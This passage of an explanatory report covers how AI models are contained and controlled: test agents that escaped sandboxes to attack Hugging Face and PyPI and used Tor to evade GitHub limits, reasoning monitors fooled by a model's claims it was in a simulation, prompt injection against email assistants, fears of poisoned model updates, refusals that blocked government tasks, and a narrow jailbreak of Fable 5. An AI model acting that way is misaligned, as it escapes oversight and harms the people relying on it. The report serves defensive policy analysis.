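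So the operator also has to notice quickly. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned repairs, so the only evidence for them so far is OpenAI's own account.

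Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for itself and its outside testers. By default, a cybersecurity sandbox should have only one outside connection, to the API of the model under test. Before every evaluation, testers should check this and have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should also check that each task is solvable. The instructions also change, from telling a model that it has no internet access to telling it not to use the internet. The old wording gave Claude a reason to think that any website it found must be fake.

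Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. Monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning can fail, though. When Anthropic tried some new monitors of this kind on the old records, they missed the PyPI attack because they also treated Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation as true. The new live monitors caught the attack reliably.

In July, AISI's general security systems flagged the unsanctioned behaviour three days after it began, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works.

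The repairs have slowed the companies down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic did so for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run of this type was still on hold in late August.

### Agents that have to go online

Developers can tolerate isolation during testing, but customers who pay for an agent usually want it to go online. A programming agent downloads packages, reads documentation and sends finished code to GitHub. An office assistant reads and answers email, and a travel assistant books flights. Some jobs, such as sorting documents that a company already holds, need no connection.

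These agents can also cause trouble without trying to escape. Willison, the software developer who criticised the refusals that Hugging Face ran into, warned in 2025 about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a stranger sends a company an email containing hidden instructions for its AI assistant to forward the latest contracts. The assistant may obey, because language models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. If the assistant can't send anything to unknown addresses, it can't forward the contracts to the stranger.

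An approved-site list applies the same idea to the web. A company might let its programming agent reach only PyPI, GitHub and one test server. Such a list would have blocked the scan of 9,000 targets in Anthropic's third incident. It would also have blocked Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, which AISI's agent used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

But the list would not have stopped the worst AISI case, which took place on GitHub, or the malicious package on PyPI. An AI company would probably have approved Hugging Face too. Popular sites are useful to agents partly because anyone can post to them, which also makes them good places to attack people or leave messages.

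A stricter rule can allow an agent to download from a site but not to upload or open an account. This would have prevented the PyPI attack, and it barely hinders an agent that only needs to install packages. If the agent's job is to publish code, the operator can instead require a person or another model to approve risky steps. Anthropic tested the classifiers that do this in Claude Code, its programming tool, on its three main incidents, and they would have blocked two.

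A short list of approved sites also makes misbehaviour easier to spot. AISI discovered its incident because data was leaving through Tor, which stood out even on a system with open internet access. If an agent is allowed to reach only three sites, an attempt to reach any other site is worth investigating, even if it fails.

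## Who controls a model that runs inside a customer's isolated network?

A list of approved sites works because the network's operator sets the rules. When a model runs on a customer's isolated network, the customer is the operator, and the network keeps out everyone else, including the company that built the model. The best-documented case is Claude on the classified networks of the Pentagon, the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that built Claude, had a contract dispute, and their lawsuits made public details that companies and armed forces usually keep secret.

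### Installing Claude on a classified network

Anthropic trained special models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through Anthropic's partners. One partner is Palantir, a defence software company that hosts Claude inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts about how the model is installed. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and has no further role in deploying it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its behaviour with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise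 the tests. If the model passes, its weights go onto servers inside the secure network, where staff can use the model without Anthropic seeing their prompts.

To change an installed model, Anthropic has to train a new one and replace the old one completely, rather than patch it like an app. The new model goes through the tests again, and the installed copy stays the same until it is replaced. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

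The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. On Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but on a classified network, only the customer and its contractors can notice misuse. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon are therefore only contract terms.

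### Two prohibited uses

Those terms were looser than the public ones. They allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. It objected to mass surveillance mainly because nobody had written the law with AI in mind. If an agency lawfully bought the location records of a million phones, it might have enough analysts to study only a few hundred of the owners. With AI, it could profile them all, and the purchase would still be lawful.

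In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official as saying that both prohibitions had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

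If Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, the Pentagon had a good objection, because an officer with minutes to decide can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted such a role, and it offered contract language ruling one out.

The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits on the model's use. Neither prohibited use seems to have been imminent. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

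### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation, which bars the Pentagon from buying Claude and its contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Both men allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

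In a March court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the government argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behaviour before or during a wartime operation, if the company felt that its "red lines" were being crossed.

### The off-switch filing

Anthropic replied on 22 April in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model in a secure government network. Its staff can't log in to change or stop the model, and it can't send changes to the model without the Pentagon's knowledge. Anthropic engineers with security clearances may work on an installed model, but only if the Pentagon lets them in and supervises them. Anthropic can therefore influence a model only before the Pentagon starts using it.

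Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down its power, but the Pentagon, which controls these networks and was well placed to contradict the company, didn't do so in the California case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. In May the government was still warning in Anthropic's second case, in Washington, that the company might "pull the plug", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

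Anthropic's defence is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that developers can prevent misuse. To show that it couldn't sabotage the Pentagon, the company had to show that it also couldn't enforce its own rules there. If an analyst used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably not find out and could not switch the model off.

In the California case, the government came to rely on the fear of a "poisoned" update. A developer could, for example, train a new version to give subtly wrong answers whenever a prompt mentions a particular kind of operation. Testers might miss this because they can't try every possible prompt. Any AI company could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, but it argued that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

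### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. On 27 August the District Court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. It found that the first law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

The government's own conduct also undermined its case that Anthropic might commit sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use its new Claude Mythos Preview.

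The second case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to pause the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

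In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to the control Anthropic has over Claude before delivery. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning applies even if Anthropic can't switch Claude off after delivery, because a refusal trained into the weights goes with them onto the classified network.

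The evidence of past refusals is limited. In one known case, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. That case shows little about Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to handle sensitive material.

Differences between the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the San Francisco case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case concerns "any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" it, which is easier to apply to a domestic company that trains its model to refuse some requests. But the courts also disagreed about the facts. The San Francisco court thought the government was retaliating against criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was rejecting a supplier that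 wouldn't accept an essential contract term.

For now the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, arguing that it exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

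### What can the developer still do?

Training is the only safeguard that works inside the network without anyone's cooperation. It works well for obviously dangerous requests, such as asking how to make a chemical weapon, but much less well for Anthropic's two prohibited uses. Suppose an analyst gives Claude 50,000 phone records and asks which numbers call each other most. Claude can't tell whether the phones' owners are Americans or whether a judge has approved the search. If Anthropic trained it to refuse whenever it was unsure, it would also refuse much of the foreign intelligence work that the contract allows.

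If a model refuses some requests, the customer might reject it during testing or find prompts that get around the refusals. If the customer's engineers can read the weights, they could even retrain the model to stop refusing, though that would probably break the contract.

A contract gives the developer a right to complain about a breach, but the developer has to learn of the breach first. US forces reportedly used Claude through Palantir in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with Palantir, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

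Whatever was said, Michael's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's questioning of a military operation among the reasons its risk had grown. A developer that can't observe its customer has to ask questions to find out whether the customer is keeping to the contract. Most companies will ask fewer questions if doing so could lose them their government business.

Refusing to supply the next version is probably the developer's strongest remaining power. An installed model keeps working as well as before, but it falls behind newer ones. For instance, a military that kept a model from early 2026 would have missed the large advances in hacking ability that followed. But this power works slowly and can't affect an operation already under way.

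It also depends on the customer having no good replacement. The official admitted that other companies were "just behind" Anthropic in specialised government uses, yet OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Even if every closed developer had refused, the Pentagon could have used an American open-weight model with the abilities of somewhat older closed models. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that a government may also try to compel a developer that refuses.

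### OpenAI, Google and gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to keep more control after installation. When it announced its agreement, it said it would offer its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards there and involve staff with security clearances. It gave autonomous weapons as a reason for offering only cloud access. A drone that picks targets by itself needs a model on board, because an enemy can jam its radio link, and OpenAI would not install its models on such devices. This restriction makes a fully autonomous weapon harder to build, but a system with a reliable connection could still send images to a model in a data centre and act on the answers.

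Running a model in the cloud does not necessarily give its developer control over it. Claude Gov also ran through cloud partners, and Anthropic had no access to it. OpenAI's control depends on whether its safeguards can block a request inside a classified network and whether its staff see enough to recognise a violation. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company had lost, but outsiders have little evidence to prove him wrong. If the safeguards work as OpenAI described, OpenAI has some of the power to interrupt military work that the government accused Anthropic of having.

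Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance to its terms after objections from the public and its own staff.

Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can run in their own buildings with no connection to Google or the internet, and has offered Gemini on it since 2025. The hardware keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, so customers can use the model without getting a readable copy. This is an example of the confidential computing that RAND's experts favoured. It protects Google's property, but Google can't watch what the customer does.

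A customer can run an open-weight model without a vendor's involvement. An agency, for example, can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, check the files, carry them across an air gap on a disk and run the model on a single high-end chip, all without OpenAI knowing.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | On servers inside the classified network | Only what the Pentagon chooses to share | Nothing until the Pentagon wants a new version |
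| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | In a classified cloud | Whatever its cleared staff and safeguards can observe | Requests that its safeguards catch, if they work as described |
| Air-gapped Gemini | In the customer's building, encrypted | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Copying of the weights, and delivery of new versions |
| gpt-oss | On any machine the customer chooses | Nothing | Nothing |

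### Should a state hold the weights itself?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models suit a government best, even though people usually think of published weights as something nobody controls. A government that holds a copy can keep using it if the vendor goes bankrupt or changes its policies or terms, and doesn't depend on the vendor's employees having security clearances. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline, which gave other governments another reason to want this independence.

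Grogan wrote in early March, before Anthropic's filing about the off switch, and the filing weakens the contrast. The Pentagon already had a closed model that no vendor could withdraw remotely. It depended on Anthropic technically for future versions, which open weights don't guarantee either. A government that built its systems on Meta's Llama can't make Meta publish a better model, though it can keep using the old one.

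Open weights also let a government retrain the model for its own work and remove refusals it doesn't want, without negotiating terms of use. But it usually has to accept a less capable model, since Grogan's claim that open models have reached the frontier is overstated. The best open models are Chinese, which is awkward for the Pentagon. Having the weights wouldn't resolve the Pentagon's fear of poisoned models, because nobody can yet inspect billions of parameters and rule out a hidden behaviour.

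The main objection is that a state that doesn't depend on a vendor also escapes vendor scrutiny. Grogan himself expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track with abilities that the public "cannot see, measure, or govern". Some governments are already independent of vendors. Mali's phone surveillance system, for example, kept running on local models after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it.

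Hegseth would reply that a company should not supervise an army. He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions that belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". He has a point about legitimacy, since nobody voted for Anthropic's two prohibitions and another company could choose worse ones. Congress can pass laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind the Pentagon whether it rents a closed model or owns an open one.

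But those who enforce such laws need to know what the military is doing, and a vendor can help reveal it. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, yet its refusal started a public argument about uses that officials might otherwise have settled in private. Its lawsuit also made the government's reasons public. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered before designating the company. He sent the committees six identical letters that didn't discuss this, and the San Francisco court gave that as one reason his decision was unlawful.

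## Can a government use the operator's power to switch a model off?

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might switch off a model on a network the company couldn't reach. But Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so they could stop both models at any time. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used that power to make both models unavailable to every customer in the world. The department could not switch them off itself, so it sent Anthropic a letter that threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Miami Herald.

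### From release to return

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and press reports supply what happened inside the government.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary reviews of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations |
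| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells senior officials that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw the model, then order it to bar foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
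| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. Amazon sells Fable through Bedrock and stood to lose business if the model became unavailable, which may have made its warning more persuasive. The Decoder (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

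Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Both accounts could be true if officials talked to the company for hours without explaining their evidence.

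### The government's reasons

The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the government's case has to be drawn from what officials told reporters. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, urged Dario Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the problem. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

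Anthropic's own statements made the danger believable, because in April it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely over the model's hacking ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if a few prompts could remove Fable's safeguards, anyone with a Fable account could in effect use Mythos.

Officials also had some reason to act before they were certain. They could reverse a shutdown, as they later did, but if a hostile group had used Fable that weekend to find a way into a water company's network, the group would still have known the way in after a shutdown on Monday. An early shutdown would have left such a group with few alternatives, because no open-weight model came close to Mythos until GLM-5.3 in late August.

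All of this depends on whether the bypass gave access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that officials maintained it did, but the government has not published the NSA's assessment or any tests of its own that would show this.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said that the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the flaws Fable found minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass.

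Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June. In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate an attack on one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

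Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a single behaviour. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic argued that it didn't unlock anything harmful. As a safety margin, the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, and it had made this margin unusually wide for Fable. By Anthropic's account, Amazon got past the outer part of the margin and unlocked some routine defensive work.

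Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. She said defenders use this kind of prompting and that it was not a jailbreak at all.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and it chose which models to compare and how to run the tests. But its central claim is easy to check, because anyone with Amazon's prompts could try them on Kimi K2.7 in an afternoon. The government could have done this before sending the letter, or over the following weekend. So uncertainty is a fairly good defence of the decision to act on 12 June, but a weaker defence of keeping Fable offline until July.

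If Anthropic is right, people could download a substitute that was as useful as Fable for this behaviour (e = 1 in the earlier formula). Blocking Fable would then have prevented almost no misuse of the kind Amazon reported. It might still have prevented misuse through a more serious bypass that nobody had reported, but the government could say the same of any powerful model. Anthropic similarly warned that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models.

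### Off within five hours

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had shut off both models by 10 p.m. This is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly, even one that its developer said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government needed only one company to comply, and Anthropic did, although it publicly disagreed with the order.

The speed depended on a few large companies running the servers that held the weights. The same letter could not have shut down the Pentagon's Claude Gov, because Anthropic has no remote access to it. The Pentagon itself would have had to remove the model.

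Turning the models back on took longer. Mythos 5 was unavailable for two weeks and Fable 5 for nearly three. After the department lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible".

### Why did Americans lose access too?

The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models, but it did not bar Americans. Anthropic blocked access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

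An operator can see roughly where a connection comes from, but the order defined foreign users by legal status. It covered people who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. A block based on location would therefore have cut off some users abroad whom the order didn't cover and missed some in the US whom it did.

| User | Under the order | With a block on connections from abroad |
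|---|---|---|
| US citizen working in Paris | Allowed | Blocked |
| French student in Boston on a temporary visa | Barred | Allowed |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Texas | Allowed | Allowed |
| Canadian citizen working in Toronto | Barred | Blocked |
| Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Barred | Allowed |

Anthropic could have asked everyone for a passport, much as OpenAI asks security researchers to verify their identity, but it could hardly have checked hundreds of millions of people in one evening. Checking the people who use its business customers' products would have been even harder. If an airline's website uses Fable to answer travellers' questions, Anthropic deals only with the airline, which may not know the travellers' nationalities either.

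The government avoided the problem on 26 June with a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back this way. A German engineer at an approved power company could therefore use the model when an American at an unapproved one could not. The government had in effect gone back to vetting organisations, which Anthropic was already doing before the order.

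Operators could prepare for a future order like this by recording users' nationality at sign-up. They could then exclude selected nationalities faster, but they would have to collect identity documents from a large part of the public. It also wouldn't stop an American from sharing a login with a friend abroad.

### How Anthropic regained permission

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also causes more false alarms in ordinary programming and debugging.

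When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeats Amazon's prompts may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier widened Fable's safety margin without making these flaws much harder to find.

According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong too, the new classifier may not have been the main reason the department changed its mind.

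Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for government research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

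The dispute also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find or obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. It might score quite high on the others, because asking a model to fix a program's flaws doesn't take much skill. Officials who cared more about ease than added ability could still have found it alarming.

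### Is using a model an export?

The order relied on export law, which normally covers things that leave the country, such as chips. The law also covers software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

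The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for the fear about military intelligence. But the second provision concerns particular countries, so it does not seem to justify barring a nurse in Norway.

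There is also a more basic problem. A Fable user sends text and receives text, and the weights never move. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had repeatedly advised companies that similar services were not exports:

- BIS (2009) wrote that selling computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the export rules when the provider sends the user no controlled software or technology. It added that such a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality.
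- In 2011, it said that foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's servers do not thereby receive an export of the customers' data, according to Learn Export Compliance.
- BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software when a foreign user runs a program on a US server without downloading it.

The third opinion left the government an opening by saying there "may be export of technology in this context". All three opinions predate chatbots like ChatGPT. A rented computer only runs what the customer gives it, while Fable can write an exploit the customer didn't know how to make.

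Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers two arguments that the department might use. The first is that if a Chinese company can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, which is called distillation, then giving it access is a bit like giving it the technology. The essay replies that programmers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model an export.

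The second argument, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that individual answers might count as technology. If Fable told a foreign engineer how to make a controlled missile part, the answer itself could be an export. This seems a much better legal theory for restricting dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves, even for harmless uses such as help with a poem.

Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the department's authority "plausible" and the facts unclear. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, thought the letter "legally deeply flawed" because there was no export to restrict. The Harvard essay called the legal backing novel and uncertain. An order limited to Anthropic's foreign staff who handle the weights would have been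 easier to defend, since showing someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology.

### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering extending export law to remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending at the end of June.

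The bill makes the government's position in June look weaker. When two senators introduced their version, they said the existing law does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). The department could answer that Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has. Even if the bill passed, the department would still have to show that an AI model is an item it can control.

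Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a model is an export, and a future administration could send the same kind of letter to another company.

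On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties also asked Lutnick for an explanation. Their twelve questions included whether his department had followed the legal process for identifying an emerging technology, who could decide to restore access, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

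The department has since issued a public rule on remote access, but it covers chips. The November rule, which limits Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go into a data centre serving such companies on a large scale. Because the rule regulates the movement of a physical product, it doesn't need to treat remote use as an export. It also deleted the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). This removed the most obvious published basis for controlling models, but the June letter remains a precedent for controlling them privately.

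### A request instead of an order

The administration was less strict with OpenAI's next model. Two White House offices asked the company to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

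OpenAI launched the limited preview on 26 June, the day some organisations regained access to Mythos. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government, which responded with feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The company hoped to release the model generally within weeks and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from defenders and others.

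This route did less damage than the Fable order. Nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a service they relied on, and the approved partners could start work at once. The government also didn't need a doubtful theory of export law, because it had asked for OpenAI's consent.

It is unclear how freely OpenAI consented. The company was already discussing the release with the administration before the Fable order, which suggests some willingness. But by the time it agreed, the government had taken a rival's two best models offline, which may have made even a polite request hard to refuse.

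An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion could ask a judge to cancel the letter to Anthropic, but a company that the government left off the GPT-5.6 list had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, calls the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime".

### Could the executive order have prevented this?

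The executive order of 2 June was supposed to provide a more orderly process. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release (Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The government would get access for up to 30 days. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The White House had also disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department in effect imposed a licence requirement on one company.

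An earlier review might not have prevented the clash over Fable. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AISI and others together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Even so, Amazon's findings reached the White House two days after release. Testers will probably keep missing some bypasses, because the public tries far more prompts than they can. A government therefore also needs a procedure for problems found after release, with agreed standards of evidence, a deadline for the company to respond, and milder options than a shutdown.

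One milder option in June would have been to block cybersecurity requests for a few days while CAISI tested the bypass. Most people use Fable for other things and would hardly have noticed. Officials might have objected that Amazon had got past the classifiers meant to block such requests, but Anthropic could also have sent every request about code to a weaker model.

Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The government would have less discretion under such a law than it had with the June letter, but its orders would have a firmer legal basis.

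### What can the European Commission do?

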